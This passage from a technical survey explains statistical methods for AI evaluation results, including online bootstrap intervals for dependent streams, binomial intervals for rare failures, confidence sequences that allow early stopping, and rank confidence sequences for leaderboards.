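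The mean squared error then shrinks as n^(−0.59), slightly more slowly than the block bootstrap's n^(−2/3). Halving the typical error takes about 10.7 times as many results instead of eight times as many. The difference is small at the size of a typical evaluation. For 1,000 results with a neighbour correlation of 0.5, the weights give a variance factor of about 2.6 instead of the full 3, about the same as blocks of ten.

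The proofs cover means and smooth functions of several means, which include ratios and F1.

### What the method assumes

The most restrictive assumption is that the stream is stationary, meaning that the probability of any sequence of results does not depend on where in the stream it occurs. This assumption fails if a deployed model's success rate falls after an update, or if an agent improves with practice. If the rate was 0.8 before an update and 0.6 afterwards, the overall mean might be 0.7, which was not the model's success rate in either period.

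Palm and Nagler make three further assumptions:

- The average eighth power of the results is finite. This is always true of scores between 0 and 1. It could fail for response times or costs with extreme outliers.
- Results that are far apart are nearly independent. Take one event that depends only on results up to some point, and another that depends only on results more than h places later. The probability that both happen may differ from the product of their probabilities, but the largest possible difference has to shrink faster than 1/h².
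- Covariances fade quickly enough for the growing memory of the weights to keep up. With β = 0.414, a covariance that falls as a power of the distance has to fall faster than about h^(−2.4). Correlations that decay geometrically easily meet this condition.

An agent that makes a mistake in its first task and never recovers breaks the second assumption. Its later results all depend on that one event, however long the evaluation continues. The evaluator can't estimate from a single run how often such a mistake happens, whatever weighting scheme they use. They have to start the agent several times with an empty memory and treat each run as a cluster.

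### The simulations and their limits

Palm and Nagler tested the method on five kinds of simulated data. The values in the first were independent. In the second and third, each value combined new noise with noise from the previous two and 20 steps, respectively. The fourth was the logarithm of an average of exponentials, and the fifth had bursts of high variability like those in financial prices. They generated each series 250 times and computed 90% intervals from 250 replicates. They compared the method with independent weights and a version of Bühlmann's correlated weights.

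All three methods had about the right coverage on independent data, particularly in large samples. On dependent data, the intervals from independent weights were far too narrow, even when the dependence lasted only two steps. Both kinds of correlated weights had about the right coverage in all five cases. The new method's variance estimates seemed slightly noisier than those from Bühlmann's weights, as the theory predicts.

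The variance formula gives the expected size of the failure. For the data with noise from the previous 20 steps, the correlations are almost exactly 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, as in the earlier example. The variance is therefore three times the ordinary figure, so a nominal 90% interval that ignores the dependence should have about 66% coverage. For the data with noise from the previous two steps, coverage should be about 72%.

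With 250 repetitions, the estimated coverage has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the experiment couldn't distinguish 88% from 90%. More importantly, none of the data consisted of scores of 0 and 1. None of the dependence was strong or long-lasting either, so the results don't show how the method would work with a neighbour correlation of 0.9.

In the simulations, redrawing Bühlmann's weights took about 20 seconds near result 1,700, when the block length increased, while the other two methods took milliseconds per update. The software probably accounts for much of this gap, since an efficient program could redraw all 425,000 weights (250 for each of 1,700 results) in well under a second. But each redraw would still take longer as the stream grows.

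About 16% of normal weights with a mean and a standard deviation of 1 are negative. Palm and Nagler note that in small samples this can produce meaningless replicates, such as a negative average for a positive quantity. With 20 results, the total weight W is below zero in about 1% of replicates.

Rare failures can cause the same problem in much larger samples. Suppose an agent fails ten times in 1,000 tasks, all in a row near the end. The failures have similar weights, and in about 14% of replicates these weights add up to less than zero, which gives a negative failure rate. If the failures were scattered, this would happen in about one replicate in 1,000. Weights that are always positive would avoid the problem, but Palm and Nagler say that proving such a scheme valid would require new theory.

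For many evaluations, a simpler way to process a stream in one pass is the delete-a-group jackknife, with blocks of consecutive results as its groups. Künsch described a jackknife of this kind. The program keeps the totals of up to 64 consecutive blocks, starting with one result per block. When all 64 are full, it merges neighbouring pairs into 32 blocks of twice the length and continues. After 1,000 results it has 62 full blocks of 16 and one that is partly full. With a neighbour correlation of 0.5, the standard error is then about 4% too small on average, with a random error of about 9%. That is similar to the accuracy of Palm and Nagler's method at this size, and the jackknife has no random weights that could be negative. Its random error stays between about 9% and 13% however long the stream is, whereas that of their method eventually becomes smaller.

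### Streams whose success rate changes

An overall mean is of little use if the success rate changes over time. Nagler, Brock and Palm (2026), in *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series*, instead put intervals around a moving average that gives recent results more weight. In its simplest form, the update for a new result x is

new average = η × x + (1 − η) × old average

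where η is a small constant. If η is 0.02, the latest result counts for 2%, the one before it for 1.96%, and so on. The average is then about as precise as a plain mean of (2 − η)/η, or 99, results. Unlike an overall mean, it doesn't become more precise as the stream continues. With a success rate of 0.72 and no serial dependence, a 95% interval for a single point in time extends about nine percentage points either side, whether the stream has 1,000 results or a million.

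The interval estimates the same moving average of the true success rates, not the true rate at that moment. If the rate suddenly drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the moving average takes about 34 results to fall halfway, to 0.7. During that time, an interval can contain the moving average but not the current rate. A larger η shortens the delay but widens the intervals.

Someone who monitors a stream looks at many intervals in succession. If each has 90% coverage on its own, some of them will almost certainly miss. The method therefore constructs a band, which is a series of intervals that should all contain their targets at the same time with 90% probability, over a monitoring period whose length the user fixes beforehand. After an initial stretch of data, it processes each result as follows:

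1. For each replicate, draw a random multiplier with mean 0 that is correlated with the previous one.
2. Multiply it by the difference between the new result and the previous moving average.
3. Apply the moving average to these products, which gives a simulated error for each replicate.
4. Use the spread of the simulated errors in one group of replicates as the standard error.
5. In the remaining replicates, record the largest simulated error so far, measured in standard errors.

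A high percentile of these largest errors replaces the usual 1.96. The program recalculates this percentile after periods that double in length and divides the permitted 10% error rate equally among the periods. The computation per result is constant, and about 100 replicates were enough in the experiments. The correlation between successive multipliers is also constant, at about 0.78 for an effective size of 99, because the moving average always covers about the same number of results.

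Nagler and colleagues prove that the bands are valid for large effective sizes when the true rate is constant and when it changes strongly. In the second case the bands are wider than necessary, because the moving average lags behind the trend and the method counts this lag as random variation. The proof doesn't cover moderate changes, which are probably the most common in practice.

The main experiments used 150 simulated series of 3,500 values for each setting. Successive values had a correlation of 0.3 or 0.6 around a mean that was constant, followed a trend with a seasonal cycle, or followed a trend with sudden jumps. The nominal coverage was 90% for the whole band. Actual coverage was above 90% at a correlation of 0.3, and slightly below 90% at 0.6 when the effective size was small. The paper therefore recommends a longer moving average when the dependence is strong.

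The alternatives did worse. Independent multipliers and a confidence sequence, an interval designed for watching results as they arrive, both had coverage far below 90%. Nagler and colleagues had expected this, because both methods assume data without serial dependence. A block bootstrap reached 90% only with larger effective sizes, and it had to reprocess the whole history at each update.

Three harder tests, with features such as long-lasting dependence and abrupt changes in both level and variability, gave similar results. When effective sizes were small, the multipliers had to come from a distribution with more extreme values than the normal distribution. Without this adjustment, coverage dropped drastically.

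The paper suggests using the method to detect anomalies and monitor online experiments, and its running example is a heart-rate sensor in a watch. Neither this paper nor Palm and Nagler's applies its method to AI evaluation results. Monitoring a deployed model would often mean tracking a failure rate near zero, which is harder than anything in these simulations. With a failure rate of 1% and an effective size of 99, the moving average includes only about one failure, so the normal approximation used in the proofs is poor.

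## Few items and rare failures (2025)

Both the normal approximation and resampling estimate uncertainty from the variation among the results. If a model never fails in 50 attempts, the results don't vary. The formula for a proportion gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/50) = 0. Every bootstrap replicate of the failure rate is also 0, because no reweighting of 50 zeros can produce a failure. Both methods therefore return a 95% interval from 0 to 0.

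A model that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of completing 50 attempts without a failure. A normal interval, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), then shrinks to a point at zero and misses the true failure rate, so its coverage is only about 64%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) computed normal intervals for models on two real benchmarks, one with 15 competition mathematics questions and one with 20 tool-use questions. Some of the intervals shrank to a point, and others extended outside the possible range of 0% to 100%.

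### What zero failures can rule out

If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less plausible a clean result becomes. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, so its upper limit is the rate at which a clean result has a probability of 2.5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 50 attempts, this is 7.1%.

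An evaluator who only wants to know how high the failure rate could be can put the whole 5% at the upper end. The one-sided limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 5.8% for 50 attempts with no failures. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The two-sided limit is about 3.7/n.

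The evaluator should choose between the two limits before seeing the results. Using the one-sided limit when there are no failures and a two-sided interval otherwise can give coverage of about 94%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies the one-sided limit to false alarms from an AI evaluation procedure. None of the 20 components that should not have triggered an alarm did so, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. This was below the 20% the study had set in advance as tolerable, but the paper explicitly does not conclude that the procedure produces no false alarms.

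To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need n clean attempts, where 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. That takes 299 attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number. With one failure the claim takes 473 attempts, and with two it takes 628. Testers have to fix the number of attempts beforehand. If they planned to stop after 299 clean attempts but continue to 473 after one failure, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

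Showing that a new model is safer than an old one can take more attempts. Kaur compares how probable a clean result is under two failure rates, one half the other. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, it takes 458 prompts before a clean result is ten times as probable under the lower rate as under the higher. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as probable under the higher rate as under the lower, so it hardly distinguishes them. By the rule of three, a claim of "below one in 100,000" needs about 300,000 clean attempts. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

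### Three intervals from two counts

Three common intervals avoid the collapse. Each needs only the number of failures, x, and the number of attempts, n, so it can be recomputed as results arrive.

The Wilson interval contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p itself. The ordinary normal interval calculates it from the observed rate, which is why it collapses at zero. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives, with z = 1.96:

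(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, extends the calculation for zero failures. Its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which x or more do. If B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the beta distribution with parameters a and b lies, the limits are

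B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) and B(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

When x is 0 the lower limit is 0, and when x is n the upper limit is 1.

The third interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate is before the evaluation. If all rates between 0 and 1 are equally plausible, the distribution after the evaluation is a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. The 95% interval is

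B(0.025; x + 1, n − x + 1) to B(0.975; x + 1, n − x + 1)

Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this particular interval, a statement that an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow. The table compares the methods on 50 attempts with no failures or two failures, and on the earlier example of 720 correct answers in 1,000:

| Interval | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 720 of 1,000 |
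|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 69.2% to 74.8% |
| Bootstrap percentiles | 0 to 0 | 0 to 10% | 69.2% to 74.8% |
| Wilson | 0 to 7.1% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 69.1% to 74.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 7.1% | 0.5% to 13.7% | 69.1% to 74.8% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.05% to 7.0% | 1.2% to 13.5% | 69.1% to 74.7% |

### Guaranteed or average coverage

The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, has at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, provided that the attempts are independent and share one failure rate. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, shows that in large samples of n attempts, the exact interval is wider than the Wilson interval by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of the true rate. For 25 failures in 50, the exact interval is 35.5% to 64.5% and the Wilson interval is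 36.6% to 63.4%. An evaluator who wants an interval five percentage points wide needs about 40 more items with the exact interval than with a Bayesian interval that uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1.

The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average, but lower for some rates. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports simulations in which its coverage was usually within 2.5 points of 95%. The lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 items and a true rate of 95%. Thulin found that, for 250 items and rates between 1% and 99%, the minimum coverage was about 93% for the Wilson interval and 88% for the Jeffreys interval.

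Low coverage usually occurs at true rates near 0 and 1, so it matters for rare failures. With 50 attempts and a true failure rate of 0.35%, the Wilson interval's coverage is 84%, because a single failure puts its lower limit at 0.354%, just above the true rate. This error is harmless for a safety claim, which depends on the upper limit. But a one-sided Wilson upper limit, with 1.645 in place of 1.96, is too low at zero failures. For 50 attempts it gives 5.1%, although a model with that failure rate would have no failures about 7% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

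For an ordinary benchmark score, the Wilson interval is a good default. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it because many of the study's rates are close to zero and come from small sets of tasks. For a claim that failures are rare, the exact upper limit is safer and has little downside.

### The simulations of Bowyer and colleagues

Bowyer and colleagues compared all five intervals on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, using 10,000 resamples for the bootstrap, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

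The normal and bootstrap intervals had too little coverage. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals were close to the nominal level at every size, and the exact interval was above it. With so few items, one can also calculate the average coverage of 95% intervals in this design without simulation:

| Interval | 3 items | 10 items |
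|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 50% | 77% |
| Bootstrap percentiles | 50% | 78% |
| Wilson | 96% | 95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99% | 98% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 95% | 95% |

The normal interval's coverage falls short almost entirely because the interval collapses to zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. With ten questions and every accuracy equally likely, this happens in 2 out of 11 data sets. In the other nine, coverage is about 94%.

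Bowyer and colleagues also tested intervals for F1, using a Bayesian model of the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The Bayesian intervals again had about the right coverage, while the bootstrap intervals were too narrow. A program can also update these four counts as results arrive.

### Clustered questions

None of the three formulas accounts for results that share a source. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) compares Wilson intervals with intervals from bootstrapping whole clusters, which were a median of 4.1 times wider. When no attempt fails, however, the cluster bootstrap also gives an interval of zero width, and the data contain no information about how similar the results within a cluster are. If 50 attempts without a failure came from ten prompt templates, counting them as ten attempts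 is the cautious choice, and it raises the exact upper limit on the failure rate from 7.1% to 30.8%.

Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model for questions grouped by a shared passage or task:

1. The model under test has an overall accuracy θ, with a uniform prior.
2. A number d determines how similar the groups are. Its prior is the exponential distribution with mean 1.
3. Each group has its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). The average of this distribution is θ. If d is large, all groups have nearly the same accuracy.
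4. Each answer in a group is correct with that group's accuracy.

To compute an interval, the program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors and weights each pair by the probability of the observed results given that pair. It then resamples the θ values in proportion to these weights and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

In simulations that drew the data from this model, it was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors gave too little coverage on small samples.

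The calculation needs only the number of correct answers, S, and the total number of answers, m, in each group, so the program can discard the individual results. It can also update the weights as each answer arrives. Under a given pair of θ and d, the probability that a group's next answer is correct is (dθ + S)/(d + m). The program multiplies the pair's weight by this probability if the answer is correct, and by one minus this probability if it is wrong. For example, with θ = 0.8, d = 2 and three correct answers out of four so far, the factor for another correct answer is 4.6/6, or about 0.77.

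As results accumulate, fewer of the 10,000 pairs fit the data, and percentiles based on a handful of pairs are unreliable. Keeping the two counts for each group is better, because the program can then draw new pairs at any time.

The prior for d is a weakness because it makes low correlations within a group very unlikely. The correlation between two answers in the same group is 1/(1 + d), which has a prior mean of about 0.6 and only about a 0.01% probability of being below 0.1. In Miller's data, the correlation was roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three benchmarks. Data from many groups would outweigh this prior, but with few groups the interval would probably be too wide for a benchmark like the third. When Bowyer and colleagues tested the method on data that didn't match its prior, they changed the distribution of θ but not that of d.

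### Comparing two models

When two models answer different questions, Bowyer and colleagues draw 2,000 values from each model's beta distribution and subtract them in pairs. The percentiles of the differences form the interval, and the share of positive differences estimates the probability that the first model is better. In their simulations, this interval had excellent coverage at all four sample sizes, while the normal interval had far too little in small samples. They also tested an exact interval for the ratio of the two models' odds of success. It had more coverage than necessary and was infinitely wide in 43.5% of the data sets with three items.

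If both models answer the same questions, the Bayesian model includes a correlation between their results. It needs the number of questions that both models got right, that only the first got right, that only the second got right, and that neither got right. Bowyer and colleagues found that the non-Bayesian methods they tested had too little coverage in small samples. They consider the simpler Bayesian method, which draws values for each model separately, a reasonable alternative.

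Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, disagrees with them about this last case. In his simulations, their paired Bayesian method became less accurate beyond about 125 questions, perhaps because too few of its 10,000 random draws fit a larger data set. An older method by Bonett and Price did better in the worst cases and ran much faster. It counts the questions that only the first model got right and those that only the second got right, adds 1 to each count and 2 to the total number of questions, and applies a normal interval. For example, if the first model alone answers 12 of 100 questions correctly and the second alone answers five, the adjusted difference is (13 − 6)/102, or 6.9 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 15.1 points.

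### How far the criticism of the normal approximation goes

The uniform-prior interval's success in the main simulation was expected, because a 95% Bayesian interval has an average coverage of exactly 95% when the true accuracies come from the same distribution as the prior. Bowyer and colleagues also ran more informative tests, in which the two distributions differed. They drew accuracies that clustered around 0.5, 0.83 or 0.17, and in other tests fixed them at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. When the accuracies were clustered, the intervals were too wide in small samples, but this improved quickly with more data. None of these tests involved failure rates of 1% or less.

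The choice of prior matters most for rare failures. After 50 clean attempts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 7.0% with a uniform prior and 4.9% with the Jeffreys prior. A model with a 5% failure rate would pass all 50 attempts 7.7% of the time, so the lower limit is too optimistic for a two-sided 95% interval. Evaluators who report a Bayesian limit on a rare failure should therefore state the prior or use the exact limit.

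The case for the Wilson interval over the bootstrap doesn't depend on a uniform distribution of accuracies. Arawjo tested intervals on 12 fixed success rates from 2% to 98% and on small random samples from real benchmark results. He also recommends the Wilson interval for a single score on 15 to 100 items, and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. A smoothed bootstrap reached the nominal coverage for partial-credit and rating-scale scores, but its intervals became too conservative as the sample grew.

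Bowyer and colleagues consider the normal approximation appropriate for evaluations with thousands of items, but they decline to name a minimum number because it depends on the circumstances. For rare failures, the expected number of failures is a better guide than the number of items. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts on average, an evaluation with 10,000 items has a 37% chance of finding no failures, so the normal interval has only about 63% coverage. Coverage is similar with 50 attempts and a 2% failure rate, which also gives one expected failure. Even with ten expected failures, coverage is only about 93%.

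## Watching results arrive and stopping early (2021 to 2026)

The intervals for few items and rare failures are valid when the evaluator fixes the number of items beforehand. When results arrive one at a time, the evaluator may instead watch the interval and stop once the answer looks clear. This can require far fewer items, but it also changes how often the final interval misses the true value.

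### What repeated looks do to an ordinary interval

Suppose a developer will release a model only if its accuracy is above 70%, and the true accuracy is exactly 70%. An evaluator computes a 95% interval after every 100 questions, up to 1,000, and stops as soon as the interval excludes 70%. Each interval, taken alone, has a 5% chance of excluding 70%, but the evaluator computes up to ten of them and stops at the first one that does, so the chance of ending with a wrong interval is higher than 5%.

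Over ten looks, the overall chance of an error is less than ten times 5%, because successive intervals share most of their data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives error rates for repeated 5%-level tests, which correspond to 95% intervals. With equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false result is 14% for 5 looks, 19% for 10 and 37% for 100. With no limit on the number of looks, the chance is 100%. According to *Sequential Analysis*, Armitage and colleagues calculated such figures in 1969.

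That the chance reaches 100% follows from a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm. The mean gets closer to the true value as results accumulate, but the standard error shrinks too. Measured in standard errors, the largest deviations keep growing, roughly as √(2 log log n). They grow extremely slowly, but they eventually exceed 1.96 or any other fixed multiplier.

Bootstrap intervals have the same problem, since they estimate the same standard error. More replicates don't help.

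An evaluator who plans the number of looks in advance can correct for them. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's solution for ten looks, which lowers the significance threshold at each look from 5% to 1.07%. The matching confidence interval extends about 2.55 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96. With 720 correct answers out of 1,000, it widens from 0.692–0.748 to 0.684–0.756. The correction no longer holds if the evaluator adds an eleventh look.

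### A confidence sequence from bets

A confidence sequence lets evaluators check the results any number of times. It is a series of intervals, one after each result, and the probability that every interval contains the true value is at least 95%. With an ordinary procedure, the 95% applies to each sample size separately. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) expresses this difference by putting "for all t" inside the probability statement for a confidence sequence. The interval at the moment of stopping is one of the series, so its coverage is at least 95% whatever the reason for stopping.

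One way to construct a confidence sequence is to let an imaginary gambler bet against each possible value of the accuracy. To test a candidate value v, the gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and the program does the following for each result:

1. Before the result arrives, estimate the probability q of a correct answer from the earlier results. A simple choice is q = (x + 1)/(n + 2), where x is the number of correct answers among the n results so far.
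2. If the answer is correct, multiply the wealth by q/v. If it is wrong, multiply it by (1 − q)/(1 − v).
3. If the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 for a 95% confidence sequence, exclude v permanently.

If v is the true accuracy, the average factor is v × q/v + (1 − v) × (1 − q)/(1 − v) = 1, so the game is fair whatever q is. If v is wrong, q approaches the true accuracy and the wealth tends to grow exponentially. Here is the bet against an accuracy of 0.3 when a model gets six of its first seven answers right:

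| Result | q | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Correct | 0.67 | 2.22 | 3.70 |
| Wrong | 0.75 | 0.36 | 1.32 |
| Correct | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.65 |
| Correct | 0.67 | 2.22 | 5.88 |
| Correct | 0.71 | 2.38 | 14.0 |
| Correct | 0.75 | 2.50 | 35.0 |

The wealth passes 20 at the seventh result, so the program excludes 0.3. The values that it has not excluded form the interval.

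Luck can also make the wealth grow when v is true, but rarely to 20. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the average final wealth in a fair game can't exceed the starting wealth of 1. If more than 5% of gamblers reached 20, their wealth alone would push the average above 1. The chance of ever excluding the true value is therefore at most 5%. This bound is Ville's inequality. It holds for any e-process, which is a process that starts at 1, never becomes negative and has an expected value of at most 1 at every possible stopping time.

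With scores of 0 and 1, the wealth depends only on the two counts and not on the order of the results:

wealth = x!(n − x)! / ((n + 1)! × vˣ(1 − v)ⁿ⁻ˣ)

A program can therefore discard the results and solve for the two values of v at which the wealth equals 20. It also has to store the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit so far, because excluded values stay excluded. After 50 attempts without a failure, the interval for the failure rate is 0 to 12.9%, compared with an upper limit of 7.1% for the exact interval. In return for the wider interval, testers may continue or stop whenever they like.

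For partial-credit scores, the factor becomes 1 + λ(s − v), where the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the score s. One gambler bets that the mean is above v and another that it is below, each with half the starting money. Because the stakes usually depend on earlier scores, the program tracks the wealth for each candidate v on a grid. The same factor works for clustered questions if all clusters are the same size and each cluster's mean score is treated as a single result.

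### How much wider the intervals are

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed confidence sequences that hold at every sample size without a normal approximation. One of them has a simple formula. With natural logarithms and scores between 0 and 1, for which the general version's constant of 1.7 can be halved, the interval after n results is

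mean ± 0.85 × √((log log(2n) + 0.72 × log(10.4/α)) / n)

For 1,000 results and α = 0.05, log log(2,000) is 2.03 and 0.72 × log(208) is 3.84. The interval therefore extends 0.85 × √(5.87/1,000), or 6.5 percentage points, either side of the mean. For 720 correct answers in 1,000, the four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Interval | Permitted looks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.692 to 0.748 | One, planned |
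| McPherson's threshold | 0.684 to 0.756 | Ten, planned |
| Betting with q = (x + 1)/(n + 2) | 0.668 to 0.769 | Any number |
| Howard and colleagues' formula | 0.655 to 0.785 | Any number |

The formula's interval is 2.3 times as wide as the ordinary one. It doesn't use the variance of the scores, so it does worse for extreme scores. With 990 correct answers in 1,000, it extends 6.5 percentage points below the mean of 0.990, while the betting interval is 0.972 to 0.998. Howard and colleagues recommend the formula only when simplicity is vital. They also give a more elaborate bound that stays within twice the ordinary width over a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes.

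Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) developed a large-sample version that, like the central limit theorem, relies on weaker assumptions. Its coverage is only approximate, so it is a poor choice for small evaluations or rare failures.

Early stopping doesn't always save questions, because confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals. If a model's true accuracy is 72%, the betting interval typically excludes 50% after about 50 questions. Excluding 70% typically takes about 7,600 questions, whereas an ordinary interval computed once would need about 1,900. A confidence sequence is most useful when the true accuracy may be far from the value being tested but nobody knows this beforehand.

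### CELEUS: fewer labels from a fixed pool

A program that can choose the next item, instead of taking items in the order they arrive, may get a narrow interval sooner. *CELEUS* (2026) presents a method for cases where judging the model's answers costs much more than generating them, for example because people have to do the judging. The model under test first answers every item in a pool. A smaller model, the surrogate, roughly predicts the error on each item. The program then repeatedly selects an item, obtains the correct label or a judgment, and updates the interval.

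It prefers items on which the surrogate is likely to be wrong. That would bias a plain average, so each round produces a corrected estimate of the pool's error rate. The estimate has two parts:

- The average over the whole pool, using actual errors for items already judged and predictions for the rest.
- The new item's actual error minus its predicted error, divided by N × q, where N is the size of the pool and q is the probability with which the program selected the item.

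Suppose the pool has 100 items, the average predicted error is 0.30, and the program selects its first item with probability 0.02. If the surrogate predicted an error of 0.2 for that item and the answer is wrong, the estimate is 0.30 + 0.8/2 = 0.70. If the answer is right, it is 0.30 − 0.2/2 = 0.20. Single estimates vary widely, but each has the pool's true error rate as its expected value, so the gambler can bet on them. Poor predictions widen the interval, but it remains valid.

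This gives a confidence sequence for the pool. The wider population requires a further allowance, because even a fully judged pool is only a sample. *CELEUS* divides the permitted 5% error equally, with 2.5% for the bets about the pool and 2.5% for the difference between the pool and the population. The allowance for that difference is

√(log(2/0.025)/(2N))

on either side. For a pool of 115,700 items, it is 0.4 percentage points. For 1,000 items it is 4.7 points, so the interval can never be narrower than 9.4 points, even if the program judges every item. An interval five points wide requires a pool of more than 3,500 items. On a smaller benchmark, the method is only useful for the score on the benchmark itself, which needs no allowance and can use the full 5%.

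The main experiments used six pairs of surrogate and target models on three data sets: SST-2 (positive or negative sentiment), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and AG News (news topics). The table gives the median number of judged items needed for a 95% interval five points wide:

| Data set | Pool | Betting on random items | CELEUS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
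| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

The savings are probably due in part to a weak baseline. The simple betting interval with q = (x + 1)/(n + 2) needs at most about 5,700 randomly chosen items to narrow to a width of five percentage points, or about 1,100 if the model's accuracy is 95%. It also needs no separate allowance for the population, because random items from the pool are a sample of the population. An ordinary interval with a sample size fixed in advance needs at most about 1,540 items to reach the same width.

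The evidence on coverage comes from simulated pools, with 50 repetitions of 1,000 trials each. CELEUS and an earlier method, Cer-Eval, both aimed for a 5% miss rate. When sampling stopped, the CELEUS interval missed the true value in 2.1% of trials and the Cer-Eval interval missed it in 16.1%. Cer-Eval uses the same results to group the items and to compute the interval, which its theory doesn't allow for. The CELEUS experiments tested candidate values on a grid, which is an approximation, but the paper also gives a more cautious version that preserves the guarantee.

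### Choosing questions from earlier models' answers

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, aim to reduce the number of calls to the new model rather than the number of labels. They start from records of which benchmark questions earlier models answered correctly, as Wu and colleagues did for ordinary intervals. A statistical model fitted to these records predicts the new model's chance of success on each question and updates the predictions after every answer. The program then chooses the question that should shrink the confidence sequence most.

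*Efficient Sequential Evaluation* compared several selection rules, including random choice, on simulated models answering 500 questions. Most of the simulations used patterns from real results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. No rule was always best, and random choice was often competitive, so the paper gives no general figure for the saving.

One reason for the disappointing result is that each question's result is divided by the probability of selecting that question. A question the program rarely chooses therefore gets a very large weight when it is selected. The gambler has to keep all stakes small to avoid losing more than the available wealth on such a question, so the wealth grows slowly. Hsu and Shekhar also tried a different kind of bet that is less sensitive to rare selections but suffers more when the predictions are poor. Predictions were worst for new models that differed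 substantially from earlier ones, which is a practical concern because evaluators often test a model because it is new.

Measured coverage was consistent with 95%, but the experiment that assumed known success probabilities used only 50 runs per setting, so its coverage estimates have a standard error of about three percentage points. The program tested candidates on a grid, and Hsu and Shekhar stress that this grid version is not strictly valid in general.

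### Leaderboards that people watch

A leaderboard has many models, so a statement about it can be wrong in more ways. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models on 2,000 questions and checked their ranks 200 times. Standard intervals for the ranks, designed for a 5% error rate, were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs. With a single planned check, their error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

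Their own method made a false statement in 1.6% of runs. For every ordered pair of models, an imaginary gambler bets that the first will outscore the second on the next question. If the questions are a sample from a population, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(difference in scores), and the program averages the results for five values of λ between 0.03 and 0.5. On a fixed benchmark, the factor also accounts for how much the remaining questions could still change.

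The program then checks every possible ordering of the models, including ties. For each ordering, it averages the wealth from all the bets that should fail if that ordering were true, and discards the ordering when the average reaches 20. It reports only conclusions that hold in every remaining ordering, such as "model A is better than model B" or "model C is in the top three". Three models have 13 possible orderings but eight have 545,835, so larger leaderboards need a shortcut or an optimisation program.

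Khosravi and Huo applied the method to stored results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with the questions in random order:

- Among the 20 highest-scoring models on MMLU, the method had confirmed 50% of the true differences halfway through the benchmark and 99% by the end.
- On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it had confirmed none of the top 20's differences halfway and 82% by the end.
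- Deciding for each of the 395 models whether it belonged in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far from the boundary and could stop early. For the top 20 alone it took 31%.

None of these runs produced a false statement. Standard methods still confirm more differences than the new method at an early look planned in advance. Halfway through, the new method did at least as well as the strongest standard method on five of six benchmarks.

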